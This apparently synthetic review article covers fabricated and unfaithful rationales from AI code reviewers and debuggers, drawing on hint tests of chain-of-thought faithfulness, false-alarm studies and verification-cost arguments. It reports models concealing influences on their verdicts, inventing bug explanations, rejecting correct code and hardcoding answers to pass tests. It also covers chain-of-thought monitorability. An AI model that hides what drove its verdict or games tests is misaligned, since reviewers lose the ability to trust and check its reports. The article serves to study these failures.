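# Fabricated rationales in AI code review, debugging and security analysis, and their cost to human trust

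## Why reviewers read a model's reasons and not only its verdict

Software developers use large language models to review code, look for the causes of bugs and sort security warnings. In each of these jobs, the model returns a verdict, such as "correct", "vulnerable" or "fixed", and usually adds a rationale, meaning the reasons it gives for the verdict. A fabricated rationale cites code, events, evidence or causes that do not exist or that nobody has established. The term does not imply intent to deceive. Fabricated rationales matter because developers act on them, for example by editing the line that a rationale names or closing a warning because of a safety check that it mentions. Even a correct verdict can come with the wrong cause.

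### Reviewing, debugging and triage

A developer who wants to change a team's shared code usually opens a pull request, a proposed set of code changes with a description, and a colleague reads it before anyone merges it. *Explaining Explanations* (Widyasari, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual cycle, in which the reviewer comments on particular lines, the author revises the code or replies, and the two repeat this until the reviewer approves or the author gives up. If a model reviews the code and returns only "not ready to merge", the author can't tell whether the objection concerns a crash or a naming habit, and still has to find out which of several hundred changed lines is at fault and what to write instead. Coding agents, which edit files and run commands on their own, now open pull requests too, and the agent's report is often the main account a reviewer has of the work.

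Debugging starts from a known failure, such as a crash, and looks for the root cause, meaning the condition and operation in the code that together produce it. For example, a program might crash at line 200 because it divides by zero, when the zero came from another part of the program misreading a settings file. A developer who trusts a tool that returns only "line 200 is faulty" will probably patch that line and leave the misreading in place. Automated fault localization is the search for the responsible code, and traditional tools rank a program's elements from most to least suspicious. *Explainable Automated Debugging via Large Language Model-driven Scientific Debugging* (2023) reports that 85% of the developers surveyed in *Practitioners' expectations on automated fault localization* (Kochhar, Xia and colleagues, 2016) wanted explanations with the results. One respondent wanted to know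 "exactly" why the tool suspected the code before deciding on a fix.

Security triage means sorting warnings into real problems and false alarms. Many of the warnings come from static analyzers, which examine source code without running it. These tools can raise many false alarms, and *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026) adds that developers may find the alerts hard to understand. For *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026), Du, Feng and colleagues collected 433 alarms of three common bug types from the advertising software of the Chinese company Tencent. Of these, 328 were false, and developers spent 10 to 20 minutes inspecting each alarm. Tencent requires a developer who dismisses an alarm to write down why, and a second reviewer then uses that note to recheck the code.

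*Closing the Gap* (2024) describes what 17 developers looked for beyond the alert when they tried DeepVulGuard, an AI tool that flags vulnerabilities in the code editor and proposes fixes. Some wanted the alert placed at the root cause, where they could act on it, rather than at the line where the damage would occur. Many used the tool's confidence score to decide which alerts to read first, even though confidence that a flaw exists is different from the flaw's severity, and 39% of the comments on the score showed confusion about its meaning. Of the comments on the explanations, 35% were favorable, 42% complained about length, and another 11% pointed out contradictions. For example, one explanation warned against an insecure function called btoa, but the accompanying fix used it.

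### The reasons that human reviewers give

Human reviewers also often leave out their reasons. Under the heading "Explain Why", Google's guide for code reviewers advises them to help the author understand the purpose of a comment, though it allows that not every comment needs this. Widyasari and colleagues labeled 793 review comments from Gerrit, the review tool that Google's open-source projects use, for whether each contained a suggestion (what to change) and an explanation (why). They found that 42% had only a suggestion, 38% had both, 10% had only an explanation, and 10% had neither, such as "ditto" or a word of praise.

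The 42% doesn't mean that 42% of authors were left puzzled, since the reason for a one-word correction is often obvious, but sometimes the reason is unclear. In one thread the reviewer wrote "Let's remove this" and the author asked why. The reviewer pointed to a similar case elsewhere in the code, and the author made the change. In another, a reviewer asked for a variable to be declared so that the programming language would recognize it. The author questioned this and agreed only when the reviewer cited a project rule.

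A sample of 298 comments with explanations yielded seven types of explanation. The most common, at 40%, points out a problem in the current code, such as a name that refers to something no longer defined. The second most common, at 25%, describes the benefit of the proposed change. Reviewers cited a rule or principle in 10% of cases, expressed a personal preference in 9% and discussed future implications in 3%; the rest pointed to similar code or described a scenario that would make the code fail. These types differ a good deal in how easily an author can check them. An author can search the code to see whether a name is still defined, or run a test to see whether a given input causes a crash, but has no comparable way to check a preference.

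The study's sample is narrow. The comments come from five projects, a filter had already removed those that looked unhelpful, and the researchers labeled only the first comment in each thread. They also had a 2023 version of ChatGPT rewrite 90 comments so that each gave a specified type of explanation, and their evaluators accepted the content of 89. Because the model was given the human reviewer's comment, this measured how well it could reword someone else's reason, which is much easier than finding one.

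### What reviewers of AI-written code lack

In the Gerrit threads, authors got a missing reason as soon as they asked for it. A reviewer of machine-written code can't do this, because no person made the choices. In *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2026), a design study by Lund University and the tool maker JetBrains, 17 practitioners listed the difficulties of reviewing AI changes that span several files. They wrote 64 notes, grouped them under trust, lack of control, quality and user interface, and voted on which groups were only annoying and which were dangerous. Trust received 12 of the 17 "dangerous" votes and lack of control the other five.

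Under trust, participants complained that the agent did not say why it had chosen a solution, what references it had used, which alternatives it had passed over or what it had assumed. They said it presented every part of a change with the same confidence, so a reviewer could not tell routine lines from guesses and had to read all of them with equal care. It also sounded very sure of itself, then reversed its position when a user objected. When the researchers sorted the notes by topic, broken code came up more often than lack of transparency (13 mentions against 5), but the researchers set it aside as a problem with code generation rather than review. That choice partly explains the study's focus on trust, although the participants' votes also favored that focus.

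Seven of the practitioners came back to sketch better tools. They drew a guided walk-through of the change and its rationale, risk marks for files and lines, and small blocks of code linked to the matching part of the model's chain of thought, the step-by-step text a model writes before its answer. In a follow-up survey of 43 practitioners, 67% agreed that such a tool would help them assess whether a change was trustworthy. They had watched an animation of a prototype but had not reviewed any code with it, so the survey measured only how appealing the tool seemed. The researchers had discarded another 54 responses because language models appeared to have written them. Heander and colleagues acknowledge that the design has a weakness, because a chain of thought may itself be confabulated and a model would also generate the walk-through.

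*Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar wish among developers at another company, WirelessCar in Sweden. In the first round of interviews, with only seven people, they most often asked for summaries of a change before they started reading and for explanations of particular details on demand. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), which reports a much larger survey, suggests that reviewers both want a model's reasons and distrust them. The survey asked 239 practitioners matched questions about human-authored and AI-authored pull requests. Of the 158 who described AI-authored ones as harder to approve, 29.7% mentioned unclear intent, rationale or human understanding, and 15.8% mentioned weak or misleading evidence, including explanations. For complicated logic, 70.9% said they would ask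 a human author for clarification, but only 50.0% would ask the person who had prompted the AI. Reasoning through the critical cases themselves most often satisfied respondents that an AI-authored change was safe to approve (55.2%, against 28.5% for human-authored changes). The respondents were describing their own habits, and nobody observed them at work.

### The cost of checking

More explanation seems to increase trust. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), software engineers trusted an AI review tool more when it gave more explanation. Greater trust is good only if the advice is sound, and the experiment did not test whether the explanations helped the engineers notice bad advice.

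Fok and Weld (2023) argue for a stricter standard in *In Search of Verifiability*. An explanation, in their view, helps someone decide on a model's recommendation only to the extent that it lets that person verify the answer, and it must make verification easy enough to be worth doing. Their goal is complementary performance, where the person and the model together do better than either would alone.

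Fok and Weld's main example is a maze. If a model answers only "yes" when asked whether the maze has a way out, a person can either trust the answer or solve the maze, in which case the model has saved no work. If the model also draws a path, the person can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. Finding a path may take an exhaustive search, while checking one takes time in proportion to its length. If the question is instead which of three exits is nearest, they conjecture that a path to the recommended exit should no longer help much, because the person still has to work out the other two, but that paths to all three exits should help.

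To support this, Fok and Weld tabulated 29 results from earlier experiments. In five of them the explanation enabled verification, and all five showed complementary performance, meaning that the human and model together did better than either alone. Of the other 24, 21 showed none. The remaining three did, but they also showed it when people saw only the recommendation and a confidence score. The pattern is striking, but none of the experiments concerned code review or debugging, and Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations were verifiable after the results had been published. Experiments that directly vary the effort of checking are better evidence. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, found that explanations reduced overreliance, the acceptance of wrong AI answers, when the task was hard to do unaided.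 Overreliance rose when the explanations were harder to understand and fell when people could earn a bonus for getting the task right.

Code is a promising case for this theory when the model claims that a function is vulnerable. The model can give an input, the line where it enters and the operation it reaches, which together are much like the path through the maze. A reviewer can trace that route or run the input. A claim that the function is safe has no such short proof, because every route matters. Fok and Weld also point out that a bad path does not show that the maze has no exit. Likewise, a reviewer who refutes one explanation of a vulnerability has not shown that the code is safe.

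To illustrate the tradeoff with invented numbers, suppose a team has 100 security alerts and a model that gives a verdict and an explanation for each.

- Analyzing an alert without help takes 15 minutes and always gives the right answer.
- Checking an explanation takes 4 minutes. Reading it without checking takes 1 minute.
- The explanation is wrong for 20 of the 100 alerts. A reviewer who notices this does the full 15-minute analysis.
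- Believing a wrong explanation costs 120 minutes later on, for instance to undo a patch in the wrong place.

| What the team does (all figures invented) | Reading or checking | Full analysis | Later losses | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the model | 0 | 1,500 | 0 | 1,500 |
| Checks, and catches all 20 wrong explanations | 400 | 300 | 0 | 700 |
| Checks, and misses 5 of the 20 | 400 | 225 | 600 | 1,225 |
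| Reads and believes everything | 100 | 0 | 2,400 | 2,500 |

If reviewers catch every wrong explanation, the average time per alert is c + (1 − p)A, where c is the time to check an explanation, p the share of explanations that are right and A the time to analyze an alert unaided. This is less than A only when c is less than pA, which here is 12 minutes. A vague explanation that takes 13 minutes to check is therefore worse than none, even if it is usually right. The third row is probably closest to real work, and in that row five missed errors account for almost half of the total time. With these numbers, the team loses time overall once it misses more than about 38% of the wrong explanations.

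Fok and Weld limit their claim to a person accepting or rejecting a single recommendation, and they grant that explanations have other uses, such as auditing a model or learning from it. Code review serves some of these purposes too. An author who learns a project rule from one comment can apply it in the next pull request, even if the comment didn't speed up the current decision. That seems a fair reason for human reviewers to explain more than the theory would require. But if the explanation is false, the author learns a rule that doesn't exist.

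### Correct, grounded, faithful and fabricated

Checking an explanation against the code can establish whether it is true, but not how the model came to its verdict. The two come apart even in a function of a few lines, written here in the language C:

```c
void save_name(const char *input) {
    char name[16];
    strcpy(name, input);
}
```

Suppose a model reviews a function that uses the command strcpy to copy an input name into a 16-byte space. The model returns the verdict "vulnerable" and explains that strcpy does not check whether the input fits, so an input of 16 or more characters will write past the end of the space (the text needs one extra byte to mark its end). This rationale is correct because its claims about the code and the cause are true. It is also grounded because a reader can trace each claim to the code or records that the model was given.

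Suppose, however, that the file also contained the comment "known security hole", and that the model changes its verdict to "safe" when someone deletes only the comment. Then the comment determined the original verdict. A faithful rationale reflects what led the model to its verdict, so this one is unfaithful because it omits the comment, even though it is correct.

For the opposite case, add one line before the copy:

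```c
    if (strlen(input) >= sizeof(name)) return;
```

The function now stops when the input is too long, so the overflow cannot happen. Another model applies a crude rule that any use of strcpy means an overflow. It returns "vulnerable" and explains that strcpy ignores length, so a long input will overflow the buffer. This explanation is faithful, because the rule did produce the verdict, but incorrect, because a long input never reaches the copy.

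A rationale would be fabricated if it included a crash from a test with a 40-character name that nobody had run. A claim can also be ungrounded but true. For example, a model given only this function might produce a rationale that includes the claim that the input comes from a public web form. The claim might be true, but nothing in the function shows this, so the reviewer would have to look elsewhere to find out.

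For an isolated decision, Fok and Weld consider faithfulness less important than verifiability. The original function supports this view, because a reviewer who checks the strcpy rationale finds a real overflow, however the model arrived at it. The unfaithful rationale causes harm later, when the same flaw appears in another file without a comment beside it and the model returns "safe".

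## Tests of whether the stated reason is the one the model used

The hint test measures how often a rationale leaves out something that influenced the verdict, as the strcpy rationale left out the comment "known security hole". Researchers plant a cue that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its rationale mentions the cue. Because they planted the cue and saw the answer change, they know at least one thing that influenced the answer, which they couldn't learn from the rationale alone.

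### How the hint test works

The test has four steps:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask the same question again with a cue that points to a different answer.
3. Keep only the cases in which the answer switched to the one the cue pointed to.
4. Count how many of the rationales in those cases mention the cue.

The result is a ratio:

faithfulness rate = switched answers whose rationale mentions the cue ÷ all switched answers

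In a hypothetical code review, a model checks 200 functions and calls 120 of them vulnerable. Researchers ask again about those 120, adding the sentence "A senior engineer considers this function safe." The model changes its verdict to "safe" for 48 functions. It mentions the engineer in 12 of those 48 rationales, so the faithfulness rate is 12 ÷ 48, or 25%. The other 36 rationales give only technical reasons, such as a length check on line 12. The calculation excludes the 72 functions that the model still calls vulnerable, because the cue had no visible effect on them.

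Some verdicts may also change by chance. If eight of the 120 would have switched to "safe" on a second request without any cue, then the engineer's opinion probably explains only about 40 of the 48 switches, and the rate could be as high as 12 ÷ 40, or 30%. If a cue never changes a model's answer, there are no switched answers to score, so the test can't show whether the model would have disclosed the cue. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) reports this result for two models in a small probe with arithmetic problems, based on five usable cases for one model and two for the other.

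### Results from 2023 to 2026

The test goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023). According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Turpin and colleagues biased the prompts for BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. For instance, they arranged the answers in the worked examples in a pattern or attributed an answer to an authority. The models' answers shifted, but their chains of thought did not mention the bias.

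In 2025 Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. Their paper, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, used six kinds of hint on multiple-choice questions from MMLU (many academic subjects) and GPQA (graduate-level science). According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it.

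Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with 498 questions from the same two sources. In 41,832 runs, 10,276 answers switched to match a text hint. He used Claude Sonnet 4 to grade the rationales for these answers, and it classified 69.7% of them as acknowledging the hint. The rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with little relation to model size. He also scored the same answers with a keyword search, followed by a panel of three other LLMs for the unclear cases.

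| Hint pointing to the wrong answer | Switched answers | Acknowledged, by Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, by keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose it in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists it as correct | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
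| It comes from a stolen answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The professor's opinion is the hint most like a senior colleague's approval of a pull request, and the two scores differ most on it. The keyword search accepted any phrase such as "the professor believes", whereas Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint. Qwen3.5-27B moves from seventh place to first between the two methods, and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think drops from third to ninth, although Young writes that the models' relative rankings stay stable. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here against 39% in the study by Chen and colleagues, a difference Young attributes to his more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgment and possible changes to the model. Readers therefore need to know the hint and the scoring method to interpret a faithfulness rate.

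The faithfulness rate also doesn't measure how often the hint changes the answer. Qwen3.5-27B switched to the hinted answer in 44.6% of runs and Seed-1.6-Flash in 22.4%. Their faithfulness rates are far apart (68.3% and 39.7%), but multiplying each model's switch rate by its share of rationales that didn't mention the hint gives about 14% for both. On Young's questions, a user would therefore have encountered an undisclosed influence about equally often with either model.

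Most people who use a code review tool read its final comment rather than its chain of thought. When Young searched each for keywords, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only about 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. He calls this suppression, but a keyword count is limited evidence for that, since an answer to a multiple-choice question may be too short to include any discussion. Still, a reader who saw only the final answers would have missed most of the acknowledgments.

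### Does silence about a hint make a rationale unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test counts incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A model's computation involves so many internal operations that a few sentences can't describe them all, so a rationale might correctly report some of what led to the answer and still omit the hint. Zaman and Srivastava first ran the hint test on three small models and three sets of reasoning questions, and about 80% or more of the rationales failed it in every setting. They then examined the failures in other ways.

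One check replaced the chain of thought with three dots. If the answer changed, the chain of thought had contributed to it. The answer changed in more than 20% of the failures in many settings, and in up to about 60%. But for gemma-3-4b, with a professor's opinion as the hint, it changed in none of 83 cases on one set of questions. Another check altered the model's parameters to make it "unlearn" one reasoning step, then asked for the answer again without a chain of thought. In Llama-3.2-3B, unlearning a single step changed the answer in at least half of the usable cases for every question set and hint. In gemma-3-4b, under the professor hint, the share was between zero and 34%.

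Both checks show that the written reasoning can affect the answer, but not that it states the main reason for the answer. For example, the senior engineer's opinion might lead a model to write "line 12 limits the length", and this sentence might then make the verdict "safe" more likely. The rationale would pass both checks without mentioning the engineer.

Zaman and Srivastava also gave the models a larger budget, in the form of more attempts at each question. They generated 128 responses per question, kept the n responses that switched to the hinted answer, and counted the c responses among them that mentioned the hint. Their measure, faithful@k, estimates the chance that at least one of k such responses mentions it:

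faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from n. With the professor hint, gemma-3-4b came close to 0.9 at k = 16, while the other two small models stayed below 0.5. More attempts made little difference when the hints were placed in metadata or conveyed by black squares beside the answer. The paper takes the rise under the professor hint as a sign that the models can report the hint's influence but often omit it from a single response.

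Some of that rise comes from the formula. If 2 of 20 switched responses mention the hint, faithful@1 is 10% and faithful@10 is 76%, although 90% of those responses don't mention it. Zaman and Srivastava answer the objection that they are picking out favorable responses by arguing that random mentions would have produced similar growth for every hint. That argument is not conclusive, because random mentions would also produce a nearly flat curve for a hint that models almost never mention. A developer also normally receives one review of a pull request rather than sixteen.

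Their mediation analysis is better evidence. It separates a hint's direct effect on the answer from its indirect effect through the chain of thought, using only chains of thought that don't mention the hint. To measure the direct effect, they added the hint to the question but kept the chain of thought the model had written without it. To measure the indirect effect, they left the hint out of the question but used the chain of thought the model had written with it. In the code review example, suppose the probability of "safe" is 20% with neither change, 45% with only the engineer's opinion added and 50% with only the chain of thought replaced. The direct effect would be 25 percentage points and the indirect effect 30.

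With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly different from zero for all three small models on all three question sets. The hint can therefore influence the answer through a chain of thought that never mentions the professor. Results for larger models were less uniform. In Qwen-3-32B, chains of thought written under the metadata hint made the hinted answer less likely. Zaman and Srivastava acknowledge that their main LLM judge was poor at recognizing mentions of the hint, with 36% precision and 31% recall on 100 hand-labeled cases. They repeated the first two checks on responses that contained no words from the hint and found the same pattern.

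These results show that a model's failure to mention a hint doesn't mean its stated rationale played no part in the answer. They don't show that the rationale is a full account, and Zaman and Srivastava accept the hint test as a useful measure of whether a model reports a known influence. Some of the reasoning through which the hint influenced the answer was also false. In one of their examples, the model supported the hinted answer by reinterpreting an "electrical path" as a physical path that must stay unobstructed.

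The omission matters to a code reviewer even when the technical reason is true. A team that sees a senior engineer's approval and a model's "safe" verdict may count them as two independent opinions. If the engineer's approval caused the model's verdict, the team has only one independent opinion and cannot tell this from the rationale.

A mention of the hint also doesn't prove that the stated reason is the one the model used. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that 73% of a selected set of chains of thought mentioned a misleading expert, but they could not establish that the mentions matched how the expert's opinion had affected the model internally. They distinguish faithfulness from monitorability, which is whether a particular person or program can detect a given behavior from the model's output.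 OpenAI stated in *Safety overview: GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) that its newest model's chain of thought had become harder to monitor.

### Tests on code

All these hint tests used general knowledge, science or reasoning questions. A limited search found no coding hint test that completes the fourth step and counts how often the rationale mentions the cue. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) plants cues in the prompts of LLM judges that evaluate code, but it measures changes in the verdict.

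Fahad, Asif and Tawhid (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Sycophancy in Code Smell Detection Using Evidence-Guided Reasoning Prompts*, came closer to such a test. They asked two small models to find code smells, which are signs of poor design such as an overlong method. They then repeated the request, adding a false or unsupported claim, for instance that the code had already passed a static analyzer with no warnings. These prompts also told the model to answer "none", so the experiment can't separate the influence of the claim from obedience to the instruction.

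Each of the three claims changed 73% of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's verdicts on 175 samples checked for Feature Envy, a code smell in which a method depends too heavily on another class. The model then missed every real case. But at most 42 of the samples contained the smell, so at least two thirds of the changes corrected a false alarm. Many of the model's correct verdicts therefore came from the claim in the prompt.

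Fahad and colleagues also counted terms about code structure, expressions of agreement and expressions of doubt in the explanations. For Feature Envy, structural terms made up 82% of those counted under the neutral prompt and between 91% and 99% under the misleading ones. The explanations sounded more technical when the prompt had supplied the verdict. The count doesn't measure how many explanations mentioned the false claim, so it can't be used to calculate a faithfulness rate.

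*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a different kind of case, in which four models received the same faulty program and made it pass its visible tests by hardcoding a lookup table of answers. The shortcut is visible in the finished code, so a reader can check whether the chain of thought disclosed it. However, this is only one example, so it doesn't show how often models disclose such shortcuts in code tasks generally.

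Li and colleagues gave DeepSeek-14B code-analysis tasks and trained a simple classifier to recognize, from the model's internal activations, whether its reasoning identified a vulnerability. The classifier worked well, but so did one that read only the text, so they could not tell from this alone what caused the model's answer. They then suppressed the activation pattern that the first classifier had found and ran the model again. The verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed random patterns. With the classifier's pattern suppressed, 13 of the 27 analyses that had identified a vulnerability no longer did.

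That is some evidence that the reasoning and the verdict share an internal cause. But the difference in verdicts was borderline (p = 0.051), and the intervention targeted the general step of identifying a vulnerability, not a particular reason such as a missing length check.

Most studies of software rationales compare the rationale with the code or with a known cause, which tests whether it is correct or grounded, not whether it is faithful. Some researchers also rewrite code without changing its behavior. If the model's verdict changes, that is indirect evidence of what it relied on. In one analysis from the study by Li and colleagues, the model claimed that null characters inside a string would make strlen underestimate the space that strcpy and strcat needed, causing an overflow. Three LLM judges accepted this even though they had the reference answer. Two human reviewers rejected it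 because all three functions stop at the same null character. Comparing the claim with the code shows that it is false, but not whether the model relied on it to reach its verdict.

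## Code review comments that read well but are wrong

Language models also report faults in correct code. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models more than 700 short programming tasks from three public benchmarks, HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs. Each task had a written requirement, a correct program and a faulty one. The models had to judge, without running the programs, whether each one met the requirement, and they often rejected the correct one.

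### Rejecting correct programs

Jin and Chen worded the request in three ways. The shortest asked only for a yes or no. A longer one also asked for a brief explanation after the answer, and the fullest asked for an explanation and a corrected program if the answer was no. The table gives the share of correct programs that each model rejected on the two larger benchmarks.

| Model | HumanEval, verdict only | HumanEval, with explanation | HumanEval, with explanation and fix | MBPP, verdict only | MBPP, with explanation | MBPP, with explanation and fix |
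|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 35.9% | 74.1% | 87.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% | 34.7% | 35.1% | 39.6% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% | 58.5% | 55.7% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% | 74.7% | 91.9% | 88.2% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% | 60.9% | 47.8% | 74.3% |

Every model rejected more correct programs with the fullest request than with the shortest, on all three benchmarks. Asking for an explanation alone sharply raised the rejection rates of GPT-4o and Llama but lowered Mistral's. Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. When Jin and Chen ran the fullest request again for a later experiment, Claude's rate on HumanEval was 46.0%, ten points higher than before, and Gemini's was 25.0%, nine points lower.

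The longer requests also led GPT-4o to accept less faulty code. It accepted 19 faulty MBPP programs when asked only for a verdict, and almost none when also asked for an explanation or a fix. But the fullest request increased the number of correct programs it rejected from 184 to 451, which would have given a team 267 more false complaints to investigate.

Jin and Chen attribute the increase to a bias toward finding fault, in which a model asked for problems and repairs treats possible problems as real. The explanations probably did not cause the increase, because the models had to give the verdict first. Unless a model had reasoned privately beforehand, its explanation came too late to change its answer. The fullest request asked for further work only after a "no", and a model trained to follow instructions may favor the answer that lets it carry out more of them. The experiment didn't test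 this, but a version that asked for equal work after a "yes", such as an argument that the program is correct, would help to settle it.

Of the 4,190 explanations for false rejections, 48.2% were based on a supposed logic error, often without an input that would expose it. Another 14.1% were based on a requirement that the task did not contain, 13.2% on a supposed boundary mistake (such as "less than" where the code needed "less than or equal to"), and 11.7% on a misreading of the requirement. Complaints about style or speed were rare. Most of these explanations are therefore fabricated rationales. Without a failing input, the reviewer has nothing to run and must work through the program to refute a claimed logic error.

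### Two checks on the explanations

Jin and Chen used GPT-4o to judge whether each explanation supported the model's own verdict. GPT-4o's explanations contradicted its verdicts 61 times, and in 93% of those cases it had rejected a program that its explanation described as correct. Gemini's explanations contradicted its verdicts 147 times, usually because it had accepted a program while describing a defect in it.

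An explanation can easily be consistent with a wrong verdict. With the fullest request, GPT-4o rejected 451 correct programs in MBPP, but the judge found only 17 contradictory or unclear explanations across the whole benchmark. Nearly all of the false rejections therefore came with an explanation that fitted the verdict, and a reader who looked only for contradictions would have missed them.

The other check covered faulty programs that the models had correctly rejected. The judge compared each explanation with the known symptom, such as a wrong output, and the known bug type, such as a missing step or a wrong operator. On HumanEval, GPT-4o's explanations matched the symptom in 98.2% of cases but the bug type in only 59.1%. The other models showed a similar gap, and the lowest match rate for bug type was Gemini's 38.2% on QuixBugs.

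The gap probably overstates how often an explanation would mislead someone. In Jin and Chen's example, a digit-counting function has a loop that stops when the number reaches 12 instead of 0. The model identified the faulty condition and gave the correct one, but it described the bug as missing logic, while the benchmark labeled it a misused value. A developer could have fixed the function from that explanation. Matching the symptom is also easy when most faulty programs return the wrong answer.

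To reduce false rejections, Jin and Chen ran the model's proposed fix alongside the original program. If both passed the tests and gave the same outputs, the fix had made no meaningful difference, so they reversed the rejection. They also reversed it if only the original passed. The average false-rejection rate on MBPP fell from 69.0% to 28.9%, but the models accepted slightly more faulty programs in most settings. The method relied partly on the benchmark's own tests, which the benchmark's correct programs should pass. Projects without thorough tests, where reviewers most need help, would probably gain less.

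The programs were short, and several of the models are now old. Newer review agents, which can search a whole project, find many real bugs. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) report in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* that Claude Opus 5 identified 71.9% of human-verified bugs in open-source projects within its five highest-ranked comments, up from 47.7% for Opus 4.6 about five months earlier. Results were much worse on a company's private code. The measure counts how many known bugs an agent finds, so an agent could score well if one comment identified a known bug and the other four were false. In some failures, agents trusted a misleading pull request description or code comment.

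### False alarms in real pull requests

Outside benchmarks, the developer's reply is often the only record of whether a review comment was right. In *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied replies to CodeRabbit, a tool that automatically comments on pull requests. They collected 31,073 comments and replies from 239 open-source projects between September 2023 and September 2025. Developers accepted 36.4% of the comments, discussed 7.3% with colleagues and rejected 56.3%.

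That rejection rate is not an error rate, because developers also turned down comments that were true.

| Reason for rejection | Comments | Share of rejections | Share of all comments with a reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm | 7,570 | 43.3% | 24.4% |
| Developer had chosen the weaker design on purpose | 4,141 | 23.7% | 13.3% |
| Developer preferred another style | 3,204 | 18.3% | 10.3% |
| Outside the purpose of the pull request | 1,763 | 10.0% | 5.7% |
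| Already done or already being handled | 822 | 4.7% | 2.6% |

Lin and colleagues group the false alarms with the last two rows as "invalid" suggestions, which make up 58.0% of rejections. But a comment can be redundant or out of scope and still be true. In one case, CodeRabbit noted that several software images were stuck on an old version of a library, and the developer replied that the project already had an issue for this. In another, it recommended error handling that the developer had left out because the code was a prototype. False alarms made up about a quarter of the comments with replies and less than half of the comments that developers rejected.

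CodeRabbit wrongly reported that a web page would keep requesting further pages of results forever. It labelled the problem "Critical" and proposed several changes to prevent it. The loop could not happen because, as the developer replied, the server indicates whether another page exists, and the code requests one only if it does.

Lin and colleagues also classified the false alarms by cause. CodeRabbit misread the code under review in 43.4% of them, was wrong about the system's design or intended behavior in 43.0%, and missed code in other files in 10.3%. The rest involved the project's development process. A reviewer could therefore refute many of these comments by rereading the changed lines, but would need to know more about the system to refute the others.

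Comments about how the code works were more often invalid than comments about how easy it is to maintain (35.1% versus 25.1%). Over the two years, the share of comments that developers accepted rose by about half a percentage point per month. Invalid suggestions also made up a smaller share of rejections over time, but the decline in false alarms alone was not statistically significant.

All of these figures depend on who replied. CodeRabbit had posted 332,693 comments in the selected projects, and developers answered fewer than one in ten. They may have accepted some of the others without replying and ignored many more. The researchers labeled 297 replies by hand and had GPT-5.1 label the rest, after finding that its labels agreed substantially with their own (a kappa of 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement). They instructed GPT-5.1 to count a reply as a rejection unless the developer agreed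 to act or called in another person, so a developer who only asked CodeRabbit a question would have counted as rejecting its comment. No one independently established that the developers were right about the code.

### Using another model to check the comments

If a second model could recognize false comments, a tool could remove them before a developer read them. Lin and colleagues trained small models to predict which comments developers would reject. The best reached an F1 score of 76%, which combines precision (the share of flagged comments that developers did reject) with recall (the share of rejected comments that the model flagged). This is only modestly better than flagging every comment, which would score 72% if 56.3% of the test comments were rejections, as in the full collection. Such a filter would also remove true comments that developers don't want.

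Pan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CRJudgeBench*, test for truth more directly. Their benchmark contains 1,199 review comments from popular Python projects, and a judge must decide whether each comment's main technical claims are correct and apply to the code in question. Experts first examined comments by human reviewers and found 764 sound ones and only 65 unsound ones. To get more unsound comments, the researchers altered 370 of the sound ones in three ways:

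- **Negation (130 comments):** They reversed a statement, for example by changing "These imports are not used" to "These imports are used".
- **Symbol (88 comments):** They replaced the name of a function or other code element with a different name.
- **Location (152 comments):** They kept the wording but attached the comment to another part of the same pull request.

The experts then confirmed that each altered comment was wrong in its new form or place. Each model worked as an agent that could search the project and read the proposed change before judging each comment. The test set had 229 sound comments and 130 unsound ones, so a judge that called everything sound would be right 63.8% of the time.

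| Judge | Accuracy | Sound comments recognized | Unsound comments caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel | 76.60% | 98.69% | 37.69% |
| GLM-5.3 | 70.47% | 98.69% | 20.77% |
| Kimi K3 | 69.92% | 98.69% | 19.23% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67.13% | 98.69% | 11.54% |
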